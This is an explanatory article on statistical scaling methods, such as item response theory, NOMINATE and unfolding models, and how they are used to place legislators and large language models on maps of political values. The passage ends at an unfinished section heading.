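# Scaling methods for placing AI systems' values in a low-dimensional space

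## What it means to give a language model a position on a map of values

Scaling methods use statistics to estimate a person's position on one or more axes, such as left to right, from their votes or answers to many questions. Political scientists use them to place legislators, judges and voters, and researchers now also use them to place large language models. They ask a model a long list of political or moral questions, then use its answers to compute a position near those of people or other models that answered similarly. In this work, "values" usually means patterns in the answers.

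### Four respondents and five questions

A small invented example contains most of the idea. Four people say yes or no to five proposals:

| | Raise income tax on high earners | Lengthen prison sentences | Put the railways in state ownership | Raise the minimum wage | Cut immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
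| Dev | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Each proposal is an *item*, and each person who answers is a *respondent*. The table, with one row per respondent and one column per item, is a *response matrix*.

Ben and Dev disagree only on the railways, while Ben and Cleo disagree on every item, so a picture of the four people should put Ben near Dev and far from Cleo. A ruler can show this, with Ben at 0, Dev at 1, Ana at 3 and Cleo at 5. The distance between any two people equals the number of items on which they disagree. For example, Dev and Ana are two apart because they disagree on two items, tax and prison sentences. The ruler is an *axis*, and a respondent's place on it is their *position*. Political scientists also call this an ideal point and write it as θ.

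Sorting the table shows why one axis works here:

| | Railways | Income tax | Prison | Minimum wage | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dev | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ana | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The answer changes only once down each column, at a point called the item's *cutpoint*. Anyone who knows the order of the four people, the five cutpoints and which side of each cutpoint means yes can work out all twenty answers.

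Real data may not fit a single axis this well. Five yes/no items allow 32 different rows, and only four of those fit this axis with these cutpoints. Suppose a fifth person, Eli, says yes to everything: higher taxes, public railways and a higher minimum wage, but also longer sentences and less immigration. Eli fits best next to Ben, but even there the axis mispredicts two of Eli's five answers. Two axes, one for the economic items and one for crime and immigration, would fit all five people without error.

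Two more features of the example apply to every real map. First, the table doesn't contain the words "left" and "right". An analyst names the axis after reading the items, and could equally have drawn it with Cleo at 0. Second, the calculation uses only the answers, so Dev would still land at 1 if Dev were a language model. It is much harder to determine whether a 1 means the same thing for a language model as it would for a person.

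### Where the methods come from

One source of these scaling methods is educational testing. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the probability of each answer from the respondent's position and the properties of the item. In an exam, the position is the pupil's ability, and the most important property of an item is its difficulty. Frederic Lord at the Educational Testing Service in the United States and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch did much of the early work in the 1950s and 1960s. IRT appealed to test makers because it puts ability and difficulty on the same scale, which lets them compare pupils who took different exams.

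The other source is the study of roll calls, the recorded votes of a legislature. In 1978, as he recounts in his short memoir *NOMINATE*, the political scientist Keith Poole wrote a program called Edith to analyze congressional votes. Like the sorting of the toy table above, Edith looked for the order of legislators that left the fewest votes on the wrong side of a cutpoint. There are too many orders to try them all. Four people can stand in 12 different orders, if an order and its mirror image count as one, but 50 legislators can stand in about 10 to the power 64. Edith therefore started from a plausible order, found the cutpoints, used them to improve the order, and repeated these steps until nothing changed.

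Poole's colleague Howard Rosenthal objected that Edith treated all errors alike. A vote with the conservative Jesse Helms is more surprising from Ted Kennedy, a liberal senator, than from a moderate. In response, Poole and Rosenthal devised NOMINATE in 1982–83 and published it in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1985). NOMINATE gives each legislator and each voting outcome a position in a space, treats a vote for the nearer outcome as more probable but not certain, and searches for the positions that make the observed votes most likely. The clean staircase in the toy table, which specialists call a Guttman scale, is the extreme case of this model, in which every legislator always votes for the nearer outcome.

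The two programs gave some people very different positions. Dennis Kucinich, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, was a real-life example of someone like Eli, strongly pro-labour and strongly against abortion. Edith ranked Kucinich third most liberal of 438 House members, whereas NOMINATE placed the same voting record at −0.35 on a scale from −1 to +1, or centre-left. Poole prefers the second placement but concedes that no placement of Kucinich is entirely satisfactory. A position therefore depends on both the votes and how the method treats errors, and the treatment of errors matters most for respondents who fit the axis badly.

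Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analysed the entire congressional roll-call record from 1789 to 1985 and found one predominant dimension, joined at times by a weaker second one. Voteview, the public website that grew out of their work, still places members of Congress on a two-dimensional map. Its *About the project* page compares this to a road map, on which members with similar voting records are close together. The main axis runs from liberal to conservative. The second has captured splits within the parties over issues such as slavery, currency and civil rights.

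The two traditions share their mathematics. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) noted in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, as others had before them, that the standard spatial model of voting is equivalent to a common IRT model from educational testing, with legislators in place of pupils and bills in place of exam questions. Testers often care most about the questions, because they want to build fair exams. Political scientists nearly always want the legislators' positions, partly to describe a chamber (such as how far apart the parties are) and partly to test theories about how legislators behave. Researchers who apply these methods to language models have so far mostly wanted to describe the models.

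### Answers, dispositions and internal states

A language model's position on a map of values might describe the answers it gives, how it is disposed to act, or states inside its network. These can differ, and the chart looks the same whichever one the position describes.

Most studies claim only to describe expressed answers. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) are unusually explicit about this in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They define a model's "ideology" as relatively stable patterns in the positions it expresses under repeated questioning, and they disclaim any view about beliefs or mental states. They point out that political scientists treat legislators in the same way, since a roll-call score summarises votes rather than private convictions. But they add that a legislator has one voting record, while a language model's answers depend on the prompt (the text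 and instructions it receives). A single model therefore has many answer patterns, one for each role or wording, so the respondent in the table is strictly a model under a stated prompt. In their study, the models answered as an imagined voter, member of Congress or Supreme Court justice.

A model's stated values can differ from its dispositions. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in what people choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles a model states in reply to a general question with its choices in a concrete scenario. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship directly. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires on traits such as empathy and impulsiveness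 into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice, then compared 25 models' ratings of the statements with their advice. The ratings predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended the impulsive course.

A model's self-reports may hardly be about the model itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' self-descriptions predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own did (+0.35 against +0.24). The same paper cites studies in which stated values did predict behaviour in particular settings, so the gap between the two is not universal. Still, nobody should assume that a position from a questionnaire carries over to behaviour. The advice in the test by Taubenfeld and colleagues is also only text, and they instructed the models to commit to one option, which removes any habit of hedging. But that advice is much closer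 to what users encounter than a rating scale is.

Measuring a model's internal states requires different tools. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it computes each next word. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam also trained a simple classifier on the activations at one layer, which scored 0.945 at separating Republican from Democratic tweets, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two figures are not on the same scale, and many tweets have no political content to detect, but Tam concludes that the network encodes more partisan information than its answers reveal.

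The classifier tracks the party of whoever wrote the tweet, not a political leaning of the model's own. The internal direction does affect output. When Tam pushed the activations along it, the completion of a sentence about Medicare for All changed from praise for universal coverage to "a nightmare for taxpayers". Yet when Tam removed the direction, some completions still leaned one way or the other. An internal axis like this may not correspond to an axis from a response matrix, even if they share a name.

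*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond describing expressed answers and concludes that language models possess an intrinsic value system. The study put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Its map is still based on answers, however. An inner value system would produce regular answers, but so would training that rewards a certain style of reply. The paper's way of representing models is more persuasive than its description of them as having an intrinsic value system. Because answers vary between runs, it represents each model as a cloud with a centre and a spread instead of a single point.

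### Why anyone wants such a map

The most obvious reason to place language models on a map of values is that people now get political information from them. Between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask, according to figures collected in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by researchers at Princeton. It is less clear whether the models' own leanings move voters. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, conversations with a model shifted people's views when the researchers had told it to argue one side, but had no detectable effect without that instruction.

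Another reason is the volume of text. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology had six models write on 107 political issues in 77 kinds of task. This produced some 148,000 texts, too many for anyone to read and judge fairly. The team sorted the texts by stance and compared them with the parties' own positions. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most of the models ended up near the centre of Swedish politics, with Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the exception. The method is simpler than a scaling model, but it serves the same purpose of comparing models with each other and with a known population.

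Scaling also avoids the need to define political neutrality. Much of the earlier research refers to political "bias", which implies deviation from a neutral point, but as Aldahoul and colleagues point out, nobody has a good definition of that point. A position shows that a model answers more like one group of voters than another, without implying that either group is right. This also makes positions useful for tracking a product over time, since companies often replace their models and the answers can drift between versions. An auditor who keeps the items and the prompt fixed can place each new version on the old map.

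### What a reader should ask of one

A map with too few axes can hide strong views. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (Gerrish and Blei, 2012) fitted a single axis to votes in the US House of Representatives in 2009–2010 and got 98% of them right, but only 80% of those cast by Ron Paul, a Republican who consistently opposed military involvement abroad. The single axis gave Paul a muted position despite his strong and unusual views. Similarly, a language model in the middle of a map may be moderate on every issue, or far to one side on some and far to the other on the rest.

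A model's position can depend on how it is measured and who is asking. Work reviewed in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how researchers draw them out. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party. The shift was small, a tenth of a standard deviation in preliminary results, but an auditor using a new account would not detect it.

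Two models that give the same answers to every item get the same position, even if only one of them goes on to give reckless advice.

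## How answers are turned into positions

The invented table of four people and five proposals sorted into a staircase because everyone's answers matched their position. Real respondents are less consistent, so a scaling model replaces the strict rule that everyone beyond the cutpoint says yes with a probability of saying yes that changes gradually along the axis. The standard derivation of this probability, like NOMINATE, assumes that people tend to prefer the outcome nearer to their own position.

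### From distance to probability

Suppose a legislator at position θ votes on a bill to raise the minimum wage, and higher positions on the axis mean a higher preferred wage. If the bill passes, the wage will be at ζ (zeta). If it fails, the wage will be at ψ (psi). The model assumes that dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, so an outcome twice as far away is four times as bad. It also adds random noise, which stands for everything that affects the vote apart from the legislator's position:

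Utility of yes = −(θ − ζ)² + noise

Utility of no = −(θ − ψ)² + noise

The legislator votes yes if yes has the higher utility. Before noise, the advantage of yes over no is

(θ − ψ)² − (θ − ζ)² = 2(ζ − ψ)θ − (ζ² − ψ²).

The two θ² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line in θ. Now let σ be the spread of the difference between the two noise terms, and let F(x) be the probability that this difference, measured in units of σ, falls below x. Then

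P(yes) = F(βθ − α), with β = 2(ζ − ψ)/σ and α = (ζ² − ψ²)/σ.

Clinton and colleagues give this derivation and assume normally distributed noise, which makes F the cumulative normal curve. Other researchers use the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is easier to compute by hand. Gerrish and Blei note that the choice makes little practical difference with legislative votes.

The formula is also the two-parameter IRT model that test makers use, in which β is the question's *discrimination* and α is its difficulty. A question with high discrimination separates pupils just below a certain ability from those just above it. If discrimination is zero, ability has no effect on the chance of a correct answer. In the voting version, discrimination is large when the two outcomes are far apart or the noise is small, and its sign shows which end of the axis favours yes. Test makers want every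 β to be positive, because better pupils should do better on every question. In politics a negative β is normal, since some bills appeal to the left and others to the right.

The cutpoint is where βθ − α equals zero and the respondent is equally likely to say yes or no. That happens at α/β, and substituting the definitions gives

α/β = (ζ² − ψ²) / 2(ζ − ψ) = (ζ + ψ)/2,

the midpoint between the outcomes. So the derivation recovers the ordinary intuition that people switch sides halfway between two options.

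Votes determine β and α, but not the locations of the two policies. For example, outcomes at −0.5 and 0.5 with a noise spread of 1 produce exactly the same curve as outcomes at −1 and 1 with a spread of 2. Many questionnaire items have no such locations anyway, because a statement like "taxes are too high" doesn't offer a choice between two policies. The formula still applies to these items under the exam-style reading, in which agreement becomes more or less likely as θ rises.

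The model also relies heavily on the assumption that, once a respondent's position is accounted for, that person's remaining deviations are independent of everyone else's. Party discipline violates this assumption because party leaders push many members the same way at once. Clinton and colleagues tested the effect on 534 votes in the US Senate of 1997–98. Under the standard model, the two parties did not overlap. When they added a term for party-specific pressure on close votes, the most conservative Democrat, John Breaux, came out level with the most liberal Republicans. The parties were still far apart, but some of the original gap had come from pressure shared within each party. Language models from one company share much of their training, which could shift their positions in a similar way.

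### Two answers, one position

For example, one bill would raise the wage from −0.5 to 0.5, and a second would raise it from 0.5 to 1.5. If the noise is logistic with scale 1, both bills have β = 2. For the first bill, α = 0, so the cutpoint is 0. For the second, α = 2.25 − 0.25 = 2, so the cutpoint is 1.

These numbers determine how probable a pair of answers is at each possible position. This probability, as a function of θ, is the *likelihood*, and the position that maximizes it is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

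| Position θ | P(yes), small rise | P(yes), large rise | Likelihood of yes, then no | Likelihood of yes to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A respondent who accepts the small rise and rejects the large one has a best estimate of 0.5, halfway between the cutpoints. This estimate is imprecise, because positions 0 and 1 are almost as plausible. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.8. Fifty such pairs of items, answered independently, would reduce it to about 0.11.

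For a respondent who says yes to both, the likelihood keeps rising as θ increases, so no finite position is best. The two answers show only that the respondent is somewhere to the right of both cutpoints. An analyst can get a finite estimate by adding a *prior*, a distribution that describes which positions are plausible before anyone answers. With a normal prior centred on 0, the most probable position is 1.1 if the standard deviation is 1 and 1.7 if it is 2. The prior also pulls the moderate respondent towards the centre, from 0.5 to about 0.3 with the smaller standard deviation, but it matters most for respondents whose answers all point the same way.

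A third respondent rejects the small rise and accepts the large one. This pattern is odd for someone with a single preferred wage, and at every position it is about one-seventh as probable as the opposite pattern. Yet the maximum-likelihood estimate is again 0.5, because the logistic model estimates position from only the number of yeses when items have equal discrimination. The estimate alone doesn't distinguish a consistent moderate from someone whose answers fit the axis badly, so an analyst also has to check the fit.

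### Estimating the items and the respondents together

So far we have assumed that the items' properties are known. In practice the analyst has only the response matrix and must estimate every position, discrimination and difficulty at once. Even a one-dimensional model of 100 senators and 534 votes has 1,168 unknowns.

The way in is that each half of the problem would be easy if somebody had solved the other half. Clinton and colleagues exploit this with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the plausible combinations of values by simulation. It begins with rough guesses for everything and then repeats three steps:

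1. For each vote, draw a random value for how much the legislator preferred yes to no. The draw comes from a normal curve centred on βθ − α, and it must be positive if the legislator actually voted yes and negative otherwise.
2. For each bill, treat the current positions as known. Fit a line relating the preferences from step 1 to those positions, and draw a new β and α from the range of lines that fit.
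3. For each legislator, treat the current bill properties as known, and draw a new position in the same way.

After enough rounds, each combination of values appears among the draws about as often as its probability given the data and the priors. Clinton and colleagues typically ran between 50,000 and 500,000 rounds and kept only every hundredth or thousandth draw, since neighbouring draws are very similar. A legislator's estimated position is the average of their retained draws, and the spread of those draws shows the uncertainty.

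The same draws can answer questions about several respondents at once. The probability that one senator is to the left of another is the share of draws in which that is so. In the Senate of 1999–2000, Clinton and colleagues found a 98% probability that Susan Collins was the median senator. They were far less sure who was 33rd from the left, a position that matters for overriding a liberal president's veto. Twenty-two senators had a discernible chance of holding that position, even though its location on the axis was estimated quite precisely. The same calculation is useful for language models, where a ranking of ten products may rest on differences smaller than the uncertainty.

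When a vote is missing, the method draws the preference in step 1 without constraining its sign. This is reasonable if absences have nothing to do with the vote in question, but that assumption is harder to defend when a language model refuses some questions and answers others.

The choice of prior can substantially change an estimated position. In 2008 *National Journal* ranked Barack Obama the most liberal senator of 2007, based on 99 key votes, a third of which he had missed while running for president. Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, reanalysed the votes with increasingly vague priors on the properties of the bills. Obama's estimated position moved from −1.37 to −1.84, on a scale where the standard deviation across senators is 1. The probability that he was the most liberal senator rose from 11% to 23%, though Bernie Sanders was more likely to be the most liberal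 under every prior. John McCain had missed even more votes, but his rank barely changed because his voting record was less extreme. Like Obama, a language model that takes the progressive side of nearly every item would clearly be on that side, but its estimated distance from the centre would depend partly on the analyst's assumptions.

Standard maximum-likelihood estimates are biased unless both the respondents and the choices are numerous, according to work by John Londregan that Carroll cites in an annotated bibliography of the field. Congress has hundreds of legislators and hundreds of votes. A study of a few dozen language models may have plenty of items but few respondents from which to estimate each item's properties.

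### How NOMINATE differs

NOMINATE starts from the same comparison between two outcomes but replaces the squared distance with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. Utility is highest at the respondent's own position, drops away on both sides, and then flattens out near zero. Clinton and Jackman write the resulting probability as

P(yes) = F(b·exp[−w(θ − ζ)²/2] − b·exp[−w(θ − ψ)²/2]),

where F is the logistic curve, b sets how strongly utility outweighs noise, and w sets the width of the bell. Close to a respondent's own position, the Gaussian curve and the quadratic one are nearly the same. Far away they are very different. Under quadratic loss, a respondent a long way to the right of both outcomes has an overwhelming preference for the nearer one. Under Gaussian utility, both outcomes are so remote that the respondent hardly cares.

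For the bill on the small wage rise, we can give the Gaussian utility curve a standard deviation of 1 and choose b so that both models have the same slope at the cutpoint. A respondent at 3 then votes yes with probability 0.998 under quadratic loss but only 0.52 under Gaussian utility. NOMINATE therefore penalizes an occasional strange vote by an extreme legislator less, which is one reason the two methods differ mostly in where they place extreme legislators.

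NOMINATE also deals differently with respondents whose likelihood has no peak. It restricts positions to between −1 and 1, so a legislator whose estimate would otherwise go to infinity is placed at the boundary. By default it drops votes with fewer than 2.5% on the losing side and legislators with fewer than 20 votes, and in larger chambers it limits how far the outermost members can be from their neighbours. Clinton and Jackman consider some of these rules ad hoc and prefer priors because they make the assumptions explicit. On the 99 votes from 2007, NOMINATE placed eight senators, including Obama, at exactly −1 and seven at exactly 1. It placed Debbie Stabenow at −0.91 with a standard error of 1.01, about half the width of the scale.

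Standard errors were a weak point of NOMINATE for years, because it estimates so many quantities together that the textbook calculation is impractical. Lewis and Poole addressed this with a bootstrap. They simulated new voting records from the fitted model, re-estimated the positions each time, and measured how much the estimates varied.

These differences seldom matter when there is plenty of data. For the House of Representatives of 1999–2000, which had 440 members and more than a thousand usable votes, Clinton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between their estimates and NOMINATE's. Clinton and Jackman agree with NOMINATE's developers that neither method is clearly better at recovering legislators' positions. They favour the Bayesian method for its flexibility, since an analyst can add new assumptions to the model without building a new program.

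### Agreement scales

Questionnaires often offer more than two answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An analyst could merge these into yes and no, but would lose the difference between mild and strong agreement. The analyst could instead number the answers from 1 to 4 and treat them as measurements, but this assumes that the step from "disagree" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Ordinal IRT models keep the order of the answers without assuming equal steps.

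The *graded response model* gives each item one discrimination and several cutpoints. An item with four options has three cutpoints, each marking the position above which a respondent is more likely than not to choose a given option or a higher one. The probability of choosing an option is the probability of choosing that option or higher, minus the probability of choosing a higher one. Suppose an item has discrimination 2 and cutpoints at −1, 0 and 1. A respondent at 0.5 has a 95% probability of choosing "disagree" or higher, 73% of choosing "agree" or higher, and 27% of choosing "strongly agree". Subtracting gives 5% for "strongly disagree", 22% for "disagree", 46% for "agree" and 27% for "strongly agree".

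The *generalized partial credit model* compares each option only with the one next to it. Its thresholds mark the positions at which two neighbouring options are equally probable, and the higher option becomes more likely relative to the lower one as the respondent moves up the axis. The name comes from exams in which a pupil can earn one, two or three marks on a question. With the same discrimination and three thresholds, the respondent at 0.5 now has a 1%, 21%, 57% and 21% chance of choosing each of the four options. These percentages differ from the earlier ones because the two models define thresholds differently, so an analyst shouldn't use item properties from one model in the other.

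Both models reduce to the yes/no formula when there are only two options. They also share its central assumption, that moving along the axis in one direction always makes the highest answer more likely.

### Fixing the origin, the unit and the direction

The response matrix doesn't determine where zero is. Adding 50 to every position and every cutpoint leaves all the distances and predicted answers the same. The unit is also arbitrary. The formula multiplies discrimination (β) by position (θ), so doubling every position and halving every discrimination gives the same predicted answers. Burnham (2023) describes the general problem in *Semantic Scaling*, explaining that the model multiplies two unknowns and many pairs of values give the same product.

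The bill for the large wage rise illustrates both freedoms. Its original formula is P(yes) = F(2θ − 2). Suppose an analyst multiplies every position by 10 and then adds 50. The respondent at 0.5 is now at 55, and the formula becomes F(0.2θ − 12). Both versions give the respondent a 27% chance of voting yes. Clinton and colleagues compare this to temperature, where a number means little until people agree on Fahrenheit or centigrade.

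The direction of the scale is also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every position and every discrimination parameter swaps left and right without changing any prediction. A simulation can switch between the two mirror images, and averaging across them would put every position near zero.

Fixing the origin, unit and direction of an axis is called *identification*. A single axis needs two restrictions. An analyst can fix the positions of two respondents, called *anchors*, as Clinton and colleagues did in some of their analyses by placing Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at 1. This settles the origin, unit and direction together. The common alternative is to give the positions an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. That leaves the direction open, so the analyst must also specify which side a familiar respondent is on. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference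 Data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023), for example, requires the Republican whip in the House to have a positive position.

Standardising also makes each position depend on who else is in the sample. Dev was at 1 on the ruler for the four invented people and is at −0.65 after standardisation. If Cleo leaves the sample, Dev moves to −0.27 without having changed any answers. Adding a batch of similar language models can likewise shift every other model on the map. So a score of 1.2 in one study isn't comparable with a score of 1.2 in another unless the studies share anchors.

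Comparisons over time have the same problem. When Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001, Clinton and colleagues estimated everyone's positions before and after the switch. Because the two periods had different votes, a general shift to the right among senators would have looked the same as a general shift to the left in the bills. The researchers therefore standardised each period separately and interpreted only relative changes. Jeffords moved to the left, but Tom Daschle, who became majority leader because of the switch, moved about 31 places to the right in the ranking, more than anyone else. If every language model on the market drifted the same way in a year, this procedure would show no drift. To detect it, an auditor would need items with fixed properties or respondents that do not change.

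Two axes require more restrictions than one because the analyst can now rotate the whole map, as well as stretch or skew it, provided that the item properties change to compensate. Clinton and colleagues give the number of restrictions needed for *d* axes as *d*(*d* + 1), which is six for two axes. Fixing both coordinates of three respondents is enough. The analyst can instead restrict the items. Jackman's *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation* (2001) uses prior beliefs about what certain votes concern to help determine the axes. For instance, an analyst might set a tax bill's discrimination on the second axis to zero.

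An axis has no inherent name because the map can be rotated. Suppose a map has an economic axis and a social one, and the analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees. One axis now runs from left-wing on both to right-wing on both. The other runs from left-wing on economics and conservative on social questions to right-wing on economics and liberal on social questions. The distances between respondents and the predictions stay the same. The same answers can therefore support a chart of "economics and society" or one of "left–right and libertarian–authoritarian", depending on the rotation. The items with high discrimination on each axis show which label fits.

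### Principal component analysis

Many maps of language models come from a simpler technique, principal component analysis (PCA). It treats the response matrix as a table of numbers, with yes as 1 and no as 0, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between respondents. This sum is the first component, and each respondent's value on it serves as a position. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the largest share of the remaining variation, and so on. Clinton and colleagues use a similar method that subtracts the row and column averages, computes the correlation between each pair of legislators' records, and extracts the main pattern from those correlations.

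PCA is quick, needs no simulation, and is good enough to provide starting values for both NOMINATE and the Bayesian method. But it has no response model, so it doesn't give the probability that a respondent at a certain position will say yes to a certain item. It therefore has no cutpoints and no natural way to calculate how uncertain a position is. On the 1999–2000 House data, it also separated extreme legislators less well than both NOMINATE and the Bayesian model did.

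Treating steps as straight lines can also make the data appear to have extra dimensions. One axis was enough to reproduce the invented table. PCA puts the four people in the correct order, but its first component accounts for only 72% of the variance. The rest goes into further components, even though the people have no second disagreement. This happens because each column switches abruptly from one answer to the other, and no single straight-line component can follow five switches at different places. Reading the remaining 28% as a sign of hidden values would therefore be a mistake, and it is a particular risk when the purpose is to count dimensions.

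### Items that both extremes reject

All the models so far, apart from a slight bend in NOMINATE's curves, assume that support for an item rises or falls steadily along the axis. Some items don't fit this assumption. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) gives the example of a survey statement that the current enforcement of US immigration law is fine. Moderates agree with it, but people at opposite ends of the axis disagree, some because they want more deportations and others because they want fewer.

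An *unfolding model* allows for this by giving each item a peak. Agreement is most likely at the peak and declines on both sides. Lei and Rodriguez derive their version by extending the choice between two outcomes to three: one yes position with a no position on either side of it. In a legislature, one of the no positions is the status quo and the other is a bolder policy that some members would rather hold out for. With quadratic loss and the noise that produces logistic curves, the probability of yes is

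P(yes) = exp[−(θ − ζ)²] / (exp[−(θ − ζ)²] + exp[−(θ − ψ₁)²] + exp[−(θ − ψ₂)²]).

If the yes position is at 0 and the no positions are at −2 and 2, a respondent at 0 says yes with probability 0.96. At −1 and 1, the probability is about one half, so the item has two cutpoints. At −2 and 2, it is 0.02. If one of the no positions moves to infinity, its term goes to zero and the model reduces to the ordinary one.

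Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use an older version from psychology, the generalized graded unfolding model (GGUM). It divides the responses to a yes/no item into four hidden answers: disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. The model applies the partial-credit formula to these four, then adds the probabilities of the two kinds of agreement together and does the same for disagreement, since the analyst sees only whether the respondent agreed. The GGUM has one more parameter per item than a standard IRT model.

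A standard model can misplace people when both ends of the scale reject the same item. Suppose the left generally favours ten bills, each with a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of magnitude 2. A mainstream left-wing member supports nine of them, and the standard logistic model puts that member at −1.10. A radical supports eight and rejects two as too timid. The model treats those two rejections as agreement with the right and places the radical at −0.69, closer to the centre than the mainstream member.

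Four left-wing Democrats first elected to the House in 2018, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, known as "the Squad", often voted against their own leadership, and so alongside the most conservative Republicans. Lei and Rodriguez found that the standard Bayesian model ranked them as centrists, while both unfolding models ranked them among the most liberal Democrats. For example, most Democrats and three moderate Republicans supported the rules for the new Congress. The opponents included Ocasio-Cortez and most Republicans. The standard model can't represent that vote because it assumes that the probability of voting yes steadily rises or falls from left to right, whereas unfolding models allow it to peak in between.

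Adding a second axis doesn't necessarily help. In their *Online Appendix* (2021), Duck-Mayr and Montgomery report that a two-dimensional version of the standard model still made the Squad look moderate on its main axis, as did DW-NOMINATE, the version of NOMINATE that links successive Congresses. A NOMINATE analysis of that Congress alone placed them on the far left, but the same analysis of the previous Congress made several hard-line conservatives look moderate. Overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem, because misplacing a handful of more than 400 members barely affects it. The GGUM and the one-dimensional standard model both predicted 96% of votes correctly.

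The errors can affect items as well as people. In a 2015 Supreme Court case about a Maryland tax, two conservative justices dissented because they thought the constitutional doctrine at issue didn't exist, and two liberal justices dissented because they thought it existed but didn't forbid the tax. The standard model estimated the case's discrimination as close to zero, as though the case had nothing to do with ideology. The GGUM fitted a response curve that peaked in the middle of the Court.

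In an ordinary survey, the gain from using the GGUM may be modest. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery gave 2,621 people ten statements about immigration, some of them deliberately moderate. Positions from the GGUM and the graded response model correlated at 0.94. The GGUM's positions matched people's own description of their ideology slightly better (0.627 against 0.618), and it predicted 45% of the five-option answers correctly, against 43%. Most respondents weren't extreme enough for the choice of model to matter, but it matters much more to someone studying the few who were.

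Using an unfolding model unnecessarily has little downside except longer computing time. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated answers from a standard model, the GGUM recovered practically the same positions, with a correlation of 0.999. Estimation is harder, though, because a respondent who rejects moderate items could be at either end, and the likelihood can have a peak at each. To keep the main simulation from getting stuck at the wrong end, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery run others in parallel, some of which move more freely. Their model also has only one axis, so the effect of a separate trait could look like a peak in agreement if the trait were related to extremity. Party loyalty could have this effect if it were weakest among the most radical members.

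A questionnaire designer can avoid much of this problem by writing statements that only one side would reject. In an existing questionnaire, an item whose discrimination is near zero is worth rereading before the analyst discards it, because both ends may dislike it. A language model's "disagree" to a statement in favour of the status quo is as ambiguous as a person's, and the analyst has to use the other items to tell which side the disagreement comes from.

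## How a language model is made to answer like a survey respondent

A legislator's row in the response matrix comes from an official record, but researchers have to create a language model's row themselves. They choose the items, write a prompt, decide what form the answer should take, run the model one or more times, and reduce the output to one entry per item. Each of these choices can change the model's estimated position, but the finished matrix does not show them.

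### Choosing the items and the role

A language model's position mostly reflects the topics with the most items. In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) drew 126 items from a pool of 1,000 political questions in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Nearly 30% of the pool concerned social welfare and poverty, and only 0.5% concerned gun control. Kabir included at least three items on every topic, but a model that was left-wing on welfare and right-wing on guns would probably still be placed on the left.

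The form of the question can also change how models rank. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 240 direct statements and 60 scenarios about language models' habits, such as hedging and refusing too much. The models' ranking on the statements was unrelated to their ranking on scenarios about the same habits (average correlation −0.07). Rankings may be more consistent on political items, but an analyst who replaces agree/disagree statements with concrete cases can't assume that the models will stay in the same order.

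The prompt specifies how the model should answer and sometimes whom it should imitate. In Kabir's conservative condition, the prompt stated that the model was no longer an AI but a person with strong conservative values, listed those values, and required an answer of A or B. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) used 75 such personas, each a short description of a political outlook, to work out which end of an axis each survey question favours. A position measured under a conservative persona describes the model's portrayal of a conservative and may be far from its position without a persona. Wording alone can also shift answers, which a later section covers.

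### Forcing a choice or coding free text

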